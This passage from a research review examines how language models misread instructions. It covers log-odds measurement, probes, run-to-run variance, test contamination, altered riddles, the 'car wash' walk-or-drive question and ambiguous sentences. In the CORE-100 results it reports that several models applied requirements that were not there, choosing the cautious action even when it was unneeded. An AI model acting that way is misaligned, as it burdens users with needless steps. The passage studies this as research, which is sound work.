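If the model gives "box" a probability of 0.06 and "basket" 0.02, the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.1 in favour of the box. The log-odds should be positive if John was away when the book moved and negative if he saw it move. Trott and colleagues also varied which place the story mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence described John's belief or where he looks. They used 16 versions of each of 12 stories, for a total of 192 passages.

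In 14 of the 41 models, what John knew reliably shifted the log-odds, always in the right direction. Accuracy was only 74.5% for the best models and 56.4% on average. Log-odds can reveal partial sensitivity to what John knows that accuracy misses. For example, a model's log-odds might fall from +2 to +1 when John sees the move, but the model would still answer "box" in both cases.

Comparing next-word probabilities can mislead because a model may favor a word such as "box" regardless of how it reads the sentence. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) corrects for such preferences in sentences that begin "The woman by the window is". The researchers compare a next word that suits the woman with one that suits the window, then run the same comparison on sentences containing only one of the nouns. Suppose the word that suits the woman gets 90% of the probability when only the woman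 appears, 10% when only the window appears, and 70% in the full sentence. On a scale where 0 means the model treats the window as the subject and 1 means it treats the woman as the subject, the model scores (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. A model may also split the probability of one answer between spellings such as "Paris" and "PARIS", so a researcher who checks only one underestimates the answer's probability, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out.

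### Asking the model, looking inside it and asking again

Many companies do not disclose their models' probabilities, so researchers often ask the model a comprehension question instead. The result then also depends on whether the model can understand the question and report its answer. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking models questions with measuring their probabilities directly. For example, a researcher could measure the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The models' answers often differed from their probabilities, and generally did no better on the tests and often did worse. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

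Their six models were all from the GPT-3.5 era or earlier, and Pasternak's results from 17 newer models complicate the conclusion. On 2,256 pairs, all 17 did better than chance when judged by probability. When asked to choose between the two sentences, the small models did worse, but the larger Gemma 4 models did much better. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise words unprompted, so the low probability of any emphasis makes the probabilities harder to compare. When Pasternak replaced capitals with random brackets, as in "$:#book#:$", scores fell on both tests, but proportionally more on the probability test. Both scores therefore depend on more than what a model knows. Users see only the reply to an instruction, so a test of replies is more relevant for instructions.

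A probe reads a model's internal representations instead of its answers. Its main limitation, as Kwon's results showed, is that a model can represent something without using it. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to behaviour by training probes to predict whether the model was about to follow an instruction. Given one prompt that Qwen3-8B followed and one that it did not, the probe ranked them correctly 76% of the time. Ranking by the model's stated confidence was correct 55% of the time, and ranking by the probability of the prompt's wording 50%, which is chance. The last figure suggests that, at least on these prompts, familiar wording does not guarantee that a model will follow the instruction. A probe also depends on its labels. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations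 of Ambiguity* (2026) derives a direction for ambiguity from a model's yes-or-no judgements of sentences such as "We reached the bank", and a model's bias towards "yes" could distort that direction.

Repeated sampling measures how dependable a model is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. One agent, DeepSWE, solved 34% on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 53% at least once but only 16% every time. The 53% is relevant to users who can check the result and try again, but those who act on the first reply should worry about the 16%.

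To test whether models follow instructions reliably across wordings, Dong and colleagues expanded each of 541 instructions into ten related prompts and gave a model credit only if it passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4%. Some drop is expected, since a model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures probably cluster on particular tasks. Some of the related prompts also add a requirement or change "at least 400 words" to "around 450", so the score reflects more than sensitivity to phrasing.

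### Threats to validity

A model can misread a request the same way every time. If the model in the loan example mixed up the two applicants, scoring A as B and B as A, the three shares would still be 73%, 9% and 18%. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that their method measures consistency rather than truth. Where a correct answer exists, they suggest marking each reply right or wrong and splitting the variance of the marks instead. This shows whether errors occur with particular intents or particular wordings. But if a model is always wrong, its marks have no variance to split, so accuracy has to be reported alongside the shares.

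#### Changes of meaning and faulty scoring

A paraphrase may change the request, and a model that then changes its answer has read it correctly. Kunievsky and Evans had two people check whether 200 paraphrases preserved the intent. One judged that 95% did and the other 91%. Together they rejected 25 paraphrases, but both rejected only 3 of these. Some of the variance that Kunievsky and Evans attribute to phrasing may therefore reflect small changes of intent. This matters less for comparisons between the five models, because they all answered the same paraphrases.

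Automatic similarity scores are a weaker safeguard. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reworded prompts scored 0.93 for similarity of meaning while sharing few words, yet human annotators rated their equivalence at only 76 out of 100. Dong and colleagues gave their checking model the code that would score the replies, so it could compare each new prompt with the exact test. The model caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts with deliberate errors.

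Rigid scoring can also make a model look more sensitive to phrasing than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to seven models in 12 formats. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the formats when the researchers took the most probable answer option as its choice. When another model judged its written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across formats fell from 28 percentage points to about half a point. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring.

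However, the study's own human check leaves room for doubt. People marked the answers to 300 questions, and for 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 formats changed whether the answer was right. Average accuracy can stay flat while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and these changes matter to a user who asks only one question. Model judges aren't a neutral measure either, since *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that their verdicts changed with the wording of their instructions.

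#### Leaked test items

Test questions often end up in training data, where a model can learn the answers. Developers search for exact copies, but reworded ones get through. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in one programming test and for 76% of those in another. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. When they trained models on reworded items from half of a story-based reasoning test, at a realistic rate of 4 in 10,000, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. Such gains mostly did not carry over to related tests. The evidence comes from code and reasoning problems, so the size of the effect on reading tests is uncertain.

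Writing new test items helps only until they are published, because later models may have trained on them. The stories about John and the book were new in 2023, but most of the models that Trott and colleagues tested are more recent. Tasks in invented languages are less likely to leak into training data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models that had done well on established tests had difficulty with such tasks. One of these models had scored 85.6% on the set of instructions that Dong and colleagues later expanded.

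#### Forced choices

A forced choice hides how strongly a model prefers one reading. A model that assigns a 55% probability to "bonnet" meaning a hat gives the same answer as one that assigns 99%. Reporting log-odds preserves the difference. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) has the model list the possible readings and assign them probabilities that add up to 1. This shows the model's uncertainty, but stated confidence did poorly in Dong and colleagues' test, so the numbers may not be reliable.

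Some models also favour option A whatever it contains. Pasternak therefore presented every pair in both orders and added the log-probabilities of the correct choices, so a constant preference for A cancelled out. As a further control, it removed the context that made one sentence better than the other. Larger models still did slightly better than chance, so the sentences themselves contained some clues to the correct choice, but the scores with context were far higher.

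#### Single runs

A single correct answer to the car wash question in the next section proves little, because it could be a fluke. Even scores over hundreds of tasks vary between runs. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, one agent's score ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% over ten identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token, did not help, because small differences in how the hardware performs and groups calculations can still change a token, which may change everything after it. Scores can vary more when a model is the judge. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores from 57.9% to 76.8% in 23 runs of the same 95 tasks, partly because the judge wrote new marking criteria each time.

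The remedy is more runs, and the number needed grows quickly as the difference to be detected shrinks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36.

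## Familiar patterns that override the words on the page

A strong prior lets a reader correct slips, but it causes errors when the writer meant exactly what they wrote. Examples include a coded message, a riddle with one detail changed on purpose, and a question whose answer depends on a fact too obvious to state. Each resembles a more familiar text, and a model can respond to that text instead.

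### Three predictions from the training task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, worked out in advance where such errors should turn up. (Autoregression is the technical name for predicting each word from the ones before it.) They argued that a system keeps traces of the problem it developed to solve, even after people put it to another use. Their comparison is the human back: the mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, people walk on two, and many of them have back pain. A language model developed to predict internet text, so the statistics of that text should affect its accuracy even where probability is irrelevant. They made three predictions about tasks that have a single correct answer:

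- A model should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text.
- It should sometimes do better when the input is probable, though this should matter less.
- It should do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on rare tasks of the same complexity.

One test used a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Only one message can produce a given coded text, so in the noisy-channel formula P(words | message) is zero for every other message. The prior should therefore have no influence, but it had a great deal of influence on GPT-4.

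| Task | Favourable condition | Accuracy | Unfavourable condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Answer is a probable sentence | 51% | Answer is improbable | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is a probable sentence | 97% | Answer is improbable | 53% |
| Encode in a shift cipher | Input is a probable sentence | 21% | Input is improbable | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Most common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |

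How common a task is also affected performance. A cipher shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, and GPT-4 did well with 13 but poorly with 12, although both require the same steps. GPT-4 could also multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but had trouble with a linear formula that has no everyday use.

McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks and found robust effects of probability. They claim that some cases are harder than others, not that models can't handle them, and they used plain prompts, knowing that better ones raise accuracy. The input's probability had a weaker effect than the output's, so an unusual question seems to cause less trouble than an unusual answer. This fits a result from Dong and colleagues, who found that the probability of a prompt's wording did not predict whether Qwen3-8B would follow it.

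### What training for reasoning changed

Their analysis covered next-word prediction but not later training, such as the reinforcement learning that taught OpenAI's o1 to work through a problem before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers tested a preview version of o1 on some of the same tasks. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still fell from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

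At first, o1 nearly closed the gap between common and rare tasks, scoring about as well on the rare version as on the common one across five pairs of tasks. But tasks that a model passes easily cannot reveal a difference, so the researchers made two of them harder. When o1 sorted lists in which every word began with "i", so that it had to compare at least the second letters, it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded messages with a shift of 12 less accurately than messages with a shift of 13 once the hidden messages were less probable.

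o1 showed a similar pattern in the length of its hidden reasoning. It formed acronyms from the first letter of each word with 100% accuracy and from the second letter with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second-letter version. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The bias may enter while the model writes its reasoning, since that is also generated text, or when it settles on one line of reasoning because the resulting answer looks plausible. As a remedy, they suggest giving such tasks to a component that runs ordinary code. This works for ciphers but not for working out what a user meant, which no short program can do.

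### Altered puzzles

Changing a detail in a well-known riddle can put its familiar answer in conflict with the words on the page. In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) took 25 classic puzzles and wrote 149 variants with different answers. In one puzzle, a man calls his dog from across a river, and the dog arrives dry without using the bridge. The stock answer is that the river was frozen. In the variant, it is a hot day with heavy rain, and the man gets soaked while not a single hair on the dog gets wet. In a multiple-choice version, the solver must choose whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

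The 11 models, released by May 2025, solved nearly all the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The five small open models scored between 22% and 50%, and gained 5 to 10 points when the prompt forbade, for example, unstated assumptions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call the main failure phantom recall, in which the model confidently reproduces the stock solution or its reasoning even though it no longer fits.

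They also credit thinking with a large benefit, because the thinking version of ChatGPT solved 48 variants that the other version missed, while the reverse happened only 3 times. But the two totals are those of o3 and GPT-4o, which are different models, so thinking may not explain the whole gap. The dog puzzle also shows a weakness of the method. A variant may be harder than the original, or simply a worse puzzle, and then a low score does not prove that the old answer got in the way. (The section on human misreadings comes to how people handle altered riddles.)

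In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) used a short problem about how many sisters Alice's brother has, and varied it without changing its structure or difficulty. Accuracy still swung widely between versions, and many models that scored well on standard tests fell close to zero. Control problems of a similar form ruled out trouble with reading the language or the numbers. Reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, did clearly better but still fluctuated. Differences in difficulty can't explain these swings, but they don't show which familiar text, if any, led to the wrong answers. The recognisable wrong answers in *Phantom Recall* are better evidence of that.

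Newer models have a version of this problem when they interpret texts. For *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 questions with ideal answers, and experts marked the replies of 17 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One question quotes a tender speech by Othello to Desdemona and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions. Othello is famous for his jealousy, but he makes this speech before he suspects anything. On 20 questions in a category that includes misleading premises and deliberately altered wording, the models averaged 25.4%, compared with 39.7% on the whole benchmark. Foster and colleagues write that on these questions the models often failed to check a familiar interpretation against the words.

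The clearest example is an argument that looks like a standard logical pattern but moves from a statement about the past to a conclusion about the future. Thirteen of the 17 answers earned only partial credit, and models often identified the pattern without explaining the change of tense. The 25.4% average needs some care because it includes two base models that scored under 3% overall. Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall score, 72.3%, so it probably scored above 25% on these questions.

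### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user who wanted to wash a car asked four chat assistants, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking. Advice about short trips nearly always favours walking, but here the car has to get to the car wash too. The question needs no specialist knowledge, and researchers can vary the distance or the errand to see how the answer changes.

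Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many developers' models, tried the question on 53 of them. Wunderlich (2026) reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 answered "drive" on a single run. When Opper asked each model ten times, 33 were never right and only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. The post also recommends Opper's own tools, but Opper published the data from every run.

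Wrong answers cited the short distance, the fuel saved and the environment. Perplexity's Sonar answered correctly on the single run, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a short drive. In the ten later runs it gave the same argument each time but concluded "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

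Opper also had the survey company Rapidata give 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich compares this with GPT-5, which was right in 7 runs out of 10, but the two figures measure different things. The 71.5% is the share of people who got it right when asked once, and most of them might do so every time. GPT-5's score means the same user could get either answer on different days.

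### Adding up the distance and the need for the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking to driving. They gave each model the question, began its reply with "Final:", and read off the probabilities of the two possible answers, combining different spellings of each. The score s is the log-odds of walking against driving, so it is positive when the model prefers walking. When the distance was 100 m, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question, with average scores from +2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1) to +13.8.

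They then changed the distance in 14 steps from 10 m to 100 km, and did the same with a question about going out for coffee. Coffee is the control, because there the distance really should decide. If a model understood that the car must be at the car wash, distance would be irrelevant to that question, and a graph of its score would be a flat line below zero. If the need for the car were just one more consideration, the score would fall with distance as it does for coffee, only from a lower starting point:

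s(car wash, distance) ≈ s(coffee, distance) + δ

Here δ is a negative number, the same at every distance, that stands for the effect of the errand.

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Drives for coffee from | Drives to the car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
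| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

All seven models fit the second description. For Qwen3-32B at 10 m, changing the errand from coffee to a car wash lowers the score by 3.5, which divides the odds of walking by about 33. The original odds favored walking so heavily that it still leads by more than 100 to 1. The need for the car changes the answer only when the car wash is 2 km away, where the distance has already made walking less likely.

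GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, favored driving to the car wash at every distance, but its score fell with distance, as the other models' scores did. It got the question right because it had only a weak tendency to choose walking, even for coffee 10 m away. Its answer alone would have wrongly suggested that it had taken the car into account.

Li and colleagues report correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the car wash and coffee scores, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because any two scores that both fall with distance will correlate. The gap also varies. For Qwen3-8B, it is 8.8 at 10 m but averages 4.9. The more important result is that the car wash score depends on distance at all, even though the car has to be there whether the trip is 10 m or 10 km.

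Adding considerations together is reasonable in itself. In logarithmic form, the noisy-channel formula gets the log-odds of two messages by adding a term for the evidence to their prior log-odds. But a fact that rules out one answer should contribute a term large enough to outweigh all the others, and the fault is that this term is too small. In a similar test, where a cheaper shop could not provide the service, the term was large enough for five of six models to choose correctly at every price, although price still influenced their scores.

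This method captures a snap judgement, because the model must answer before it can write any reasoning. That may be why GPT-OSS-20B favored the answer "walk" even when the coffee was 100 km away. It may also explain why GPT-OSS-120B passed this test but answered "drive" in only one of Opper's ten runs, which also required it to give its reasoning.

### Missing a requirement, or seeing it everywhere

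To find out how common such errors are, Li and colleagues wrote 142 scenarios in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, favours an option that an unstated requirement rules out. Fourteen models averaged 84.2% accuracy. They did worst, averaging 61.5%, when an object had to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. They averaged 82% to 93% on other requirements, such as a shop being open or a load being light enough to carry. Accuracy also rose as the cue weakened, from 70% with a strong cue to 84% with a weak one in 19 scenarios that came in three versions.

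However, a model could answer "drive" to the car wash question just because it favours the cautious option. Such a model would still recommend driving if the trip were only to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues therefore built a second test, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit. In one pair, the object is either a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. Human raters had to agree on the better action in both versions, and the edit had to change which action was better. Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026. The first two columns of figures below show how often the models chose the action that the requirement calls for, first when the requirement applied and then when the edit had removed it. The last column covers only scenarios in which an object must be at the destination.

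| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | not reported |

By mid-2026 the best models almost never missed unstated requirements, at least on this test, but others still did. When the errand was to have new tyres fitted across the street, the ten models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. The models that never missed a requirement also applied requirements that weren't there. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action in both versions of 19 pairs. A test with only the first version would have counted all 19 as successes. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two versions as well as the raters did, and the raters' figures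 are inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.

The car wash question had been famous for months by then, so some models may have learned "drive" from their training data as the stock answer to another familiar riddle. Such learning cannot explain the whole pattern, because models applied requirements that weren't there about equally often in every kind of scenario, not just those about cars. None of these car wash results is from after July 2026, so they don't show how models released since then would do.

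### Knowing the fact and not using it

A model that recommends walking to a car wash can usually explain that the car needs to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) followed up Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", and the model corrected itself in 95% to 100% of cases under three of the prompts tested. Jo acknowledges that this question points to the mistake, but the corrections rule out simple ignorance about car washes.

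Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested whether two open models represent the missing fact internally. They trained probes to distinguish scenarios with a hidden requirement from versions without it. The probes were 94.5% accurate in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% accurate in GPT-OSS-20B, where guessing would give 50%. The items were based on the earlier scenarios, whose paired versions differ by about ten words on average, so the probes may have partly detected differences in wording.

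A second experiment tested whether the information affects the answer. The researchers ran a prompt that stated the requirement, copied one internal activation from it, and pasted that into the model while it processed the ordinary prompt. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.4, which multiplies the odds by about 600, and it had little effect where no requirement applied. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same operation changed nothing, for reasons that remain unclear. At least in Qwen, then, the information can change the answer once it is active enough, much as steering did in Kwon's study of people who wanted recognition.

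Models miss an impossibility in a request more often when the request contains more numbers. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found this in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, which tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that contain an impossibility, such as filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station, surrounded by figures that suggest a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 caught the problem and declined to carry on in 54.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, while eight of the models did so in fewer than 30%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept the requests on which a strong model had failed.

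Some models pointed out the impossibility and then helped anyway. GLM-5.1 did so in 44% of all its answers. Wu and colleagues took such answers from four models and asked the models about the underlying fact on its own. More than 90% of the replies were right. They conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. That conclusion is almost guaranteed for these cases, since the first answers had already mentioned the problem. The result tells us less about cases where a model did the calculation without mentioning the problem.

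### Prompts that put the goal first

If the model can produce the fact but does so too late, having it write the fact down before answering should help. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a job interview method called STAR, which asks for the situation, task, action and result in that order. Jo ran each version of the prompt 20 times, with the car wash 100 m away.

| Prompt | Answered "drive" |
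|---|---|
| Question alone | 0% |
| Role of expert adviser | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user | 30% |
| Role and STAR | 85% |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 95% |
| All of these plus retrieved background | 100% |

Jo traces the gain to the "task" step. In all 17 successful STAR trials, the model described a task about the car, such as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task as getting the person there. Once the task is about moving the car, driving follows naturally. Providing facts about the user, including where the car was parked, raised the score to only 30%.

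The small differences at the bottom of the table mean little, because the steps from 85% to 95% to 100% are each only one or two trials. Jo also reports that STAR paradoxically makes the remaining errors harder to correct, but this claim rests on four wrong answers, two of which the model corrected.

In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 100 trials right with the STAR prompt, which was about ten lines long. Jo then put the same STAR instructions inside the prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product. That prompt had grown to over 60 lines, and the model got 0 of 20 trials right with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

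Jo argues that the longer prompt made the model answer before it reasoned. That prompt told the model, among other things, to lead with specifics and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. In one reply, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, inferred that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Token order would explain the contradiction, since the reasoning came too late to affect the opening.

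But that reply came from a separate manual test and was not typical. In the condition with no correct answers, none of the model's 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. The model had missed the point, rather than answering hastily and then reasoning correctly. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, and Jo did not remove the instructions one at a time to see which caused the loss. The loss is real, at least for this prompt, but its cause could be the answer-first order, the word limit, the role or the number of instructions. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 with the bare question, so it is unclear how much of its perfect score was due to STAR.

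Such prompts may make a model favour driving without making it notice the car. Jo's test cannot rule this out because it included only the question to which "drive" is the answer. Li and colleagues used their 100 pairs to test three similar prompts on four models. The prompts asked for step-by-step thinking, a list of necessary conditions, or the steps or resources that the goal requires. Of the 12 combinations, only asking DeepSeek R1 for the goal's steps or resources reliably helped a model tell the paired versions apart, and the gain was about 4 percentage points. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, led R1 to apply requirements that were not there 31 points more often.

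Wu and colleagues report much larger gains from telling a model to check first whether a task is feasible. But all of their requests were impossible, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. STAR may still work as Jo describes, and the 17 task statements are some evidence that it does. Settling this would require testing the same prompt with a user who only wants to buy a gift card.

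### Whether the question is underspecified

Some people would say that the models are not misreading anything, because the question never states where the car is, and it might already be at the car wash. The question also presents walking as an option. Someone who knows the car has to come has little reason to ask, so a cooperative reader could infer that the car doesn't need to make the trip.

Some evidence supports this. More than a quarter of the people in Opper's survey chose "walk", though some may have answered in a hurry. The original car wash scenario, the most famous example of this error, also failed when Li and colleagues tested candidates for CORE-100 with human raters, even after a rewrite. At least four of five raters had to agree on the action, and a question that 71.5% of people answer the same way would meet that condition only about 56% of the time. The scenario could also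 have failed for other reasons, such as unnatural wording or trouble with the version that removed the requirement, but it is still not the cleanest example of the error.

The models that answered "walk" don't seem to have assumed that the car was already at the car wash, though that would make the answer defensible. By Jo's count, Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the question as one about distance in about 70% of its failures, and in another 20% it added arguments about fuel or the environment. In the remaining 10%, it acknowledged that the car had to be there and recommended walking anyway. When the prompt said the car was in the user's driveway, the model still recommended walking in most trials. In the distance tests, all seven models recommended driving to a car wash 3 km away, which they would have had no reason to do if they assumed the car was already there.

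*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an open model that raised the possibility that the car was already parked near the car wash but did not follow it up. The study argues that when a model has fixed its answer in advance, it uses the reasoning that follows to defend the answer rather than test it. A reader who took the missing information seriously could ask where the car is, as discussed in the section on incomplete requests, or reply "drive, unless the car is already there".

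## Sentences with more than one reading

An online shopper tells an AI assistant to "return the phone and computer accessories I purchased last month". The shopper may want to return a phone and some computer accessories, or only accessories for a phone and a computer. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this request to illustrate the risk that an assistant will pick one reading and act on it. The models that failed the car wash question had overlooked something that would have settled the answer, but the wording of this request permits both readings, so even an assistant that reads it carefully may be unable to tell which one the shopper meant.

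### Kinds of ambiguity

| Kind | Instruction | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical: a word has several meanings | "Order a new mouse for the lab" | A computer mouse, or an animal |
| Structural: the words can group in different ways | "Return the phone and computer accessories" | A phone and computer accessories, or accessories for both |
| Scope: words like "a", "every" and "not" can apply in different orders | "Assign a reviewer to every report" | One reviewer for all the reports, or one for each |
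| Referential: a word can point to different things | "Take the plate off the shelf and clean it" | Clean the plate, or clean the shelf |

One reading is often far likelier than the other. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* gives the example "Sita dropped the plate. It shattered", where "it" naturally refers to the plate. But the speaker's intention determines what "it" refers to, so someone pointing at a broken floor tile could mean the tile.

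A vague instruction has one meaning with an unclear boundary. If a manager asks for a list of suppliers "unlikely" to deliver on time, everyone understands the word but may disagree about whether a 30% chance of on-time delivery qualifies. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares the numbers that models and people attach to such words. The models ranked the words in the same order as people, but gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people did. "Possible" is a borderline case because people's estimates for it fall into two groups, as if it had two meanings. The models' estimates also differed from one another more for "possible" than for any other word.

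An underspecified instruction lacks something the reader needs. "Book me a flight to Boston" has one clear meaning but no date. A model can list the two kinds of mouse and choose between them, but a missing date does not give it a short list of readings to choose from. (The next section covers how models handle missing information, and whether they ask about it.)

### What an ideal predictor would do

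A predictor that handled ambiguity perfectly would keep every live reading in play and weight each by its plausibility:

P(continuation | sentence) = Σ P(reading | sentence) × P(continuation | reading)

The sum runs over all the readings. Suppose that 80% of people who write "Order a new mouse for the lab" want a computer mouse, the rest want an animal, and the text later reveals which they meant. A model that assigns probabilities of 80% and 20% to the two outcomes has an average loss of 0.50 at that point. A model that assigns 99% to the computer mouse has an average loss of 0.93, because its loss is high in the one case in five where the writer meant the animal. Training on text alone therefore penalises a model for dropping a reading that writers sometimes intend.

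In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models recognize that a sentence can have more than one reading. They built AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 English examples, about a third of them ambiguous. Each ambiguous example comes with an unambiguous rewrite for each reading. The rewrites of "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", for example, replace "I'm afraid" with "I'm worried" or "I'm sorry to share". They had a model write 100 continuations of each rewrite, then measured how much less probable the same continuations were after the original sentence.

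For an ideal predictor, this drop in the log-probability of a reading's continuations is at most −ln w, where w is the probability of the reading. The limit is 0.69 for a reading with a probability of 50% and 4.6 for one with a probability of 1%. Liu and colleagues used a looser criterion, which required only that the drop be smaller for the true readings than for a sentence with one noun replaced, such as "library" for "school". The four models tested met this criterion for 69% to 81% of the sentences, compared with 33% for guessing. The models evidently gave some probability to more than one reading, but the test cannot show whether those probabilities were right.

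Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested how plausibility affects the reading of ambiguous Turkish sentences like "The bodyguard of the model, who ran away from reporters, was very strong". Either person could have run away, but a model has more reason than a bodyguard to avoid reporters. Twenty sentences made one noun more plausible, and twenty made the other more plausible. The choices of 86 native speakers shifted strongly with plausibility, whereas the preferences of three language models shifted weakly, inconsistently or in the wrong direction. The comparison is indirect because people answered a question, while Karakaş measured the language models' preferences by the probabilities they gave to two continuations. Two of the language models were also very small.

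*Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* reports mixed results for older models of up to 7 billion parameters. For "Every child climbed a tree", most of the models, like people, preferred the reading with a different tree for each child. For "A child climbed every tree", most of the models preferred the reading with a different child for each tree, while people prefer the reading with a single child.

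### The curse of ambiguity

Real models fall short partly because a spread-out distribution is harder to learn than one concentrated on a single token. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) show this mathematically and in trained models in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*. They use "ambiguity" for any uncertainty about the next token. For example, "The cat sat on the" is ambiguous in this sense because it can continue with "mat", "floor" or "couch", even though it has only one reading. A sentence with two readings usually adds to this uncertainty, because the continuations of both have to remain possible.

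Part of the difficulty comes from the architecture. The network condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, called an embedding, and a final layer converts these into a score for each of the d tokens in the vocabulary. If a text always continues with the same token, the final layer has to store one association. If it can continue with any of k equally likely tokens, the layer has to store k associations, and these interfere with what it has stored for other texts. Zucchet and colleagues prove that the number of texts it can handle accurately is, apart from logarithmic factors, proportional to

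h × d / k

Doubling the number of possible continuations therefore halves the number of texts that fit. The embedding size h must also be at least 2k for the final layer to represent every possible set of k equally likely tokens, even if the rest of the network produces ideal embeddings. If the embeddings are less than ideal, h must be larger.

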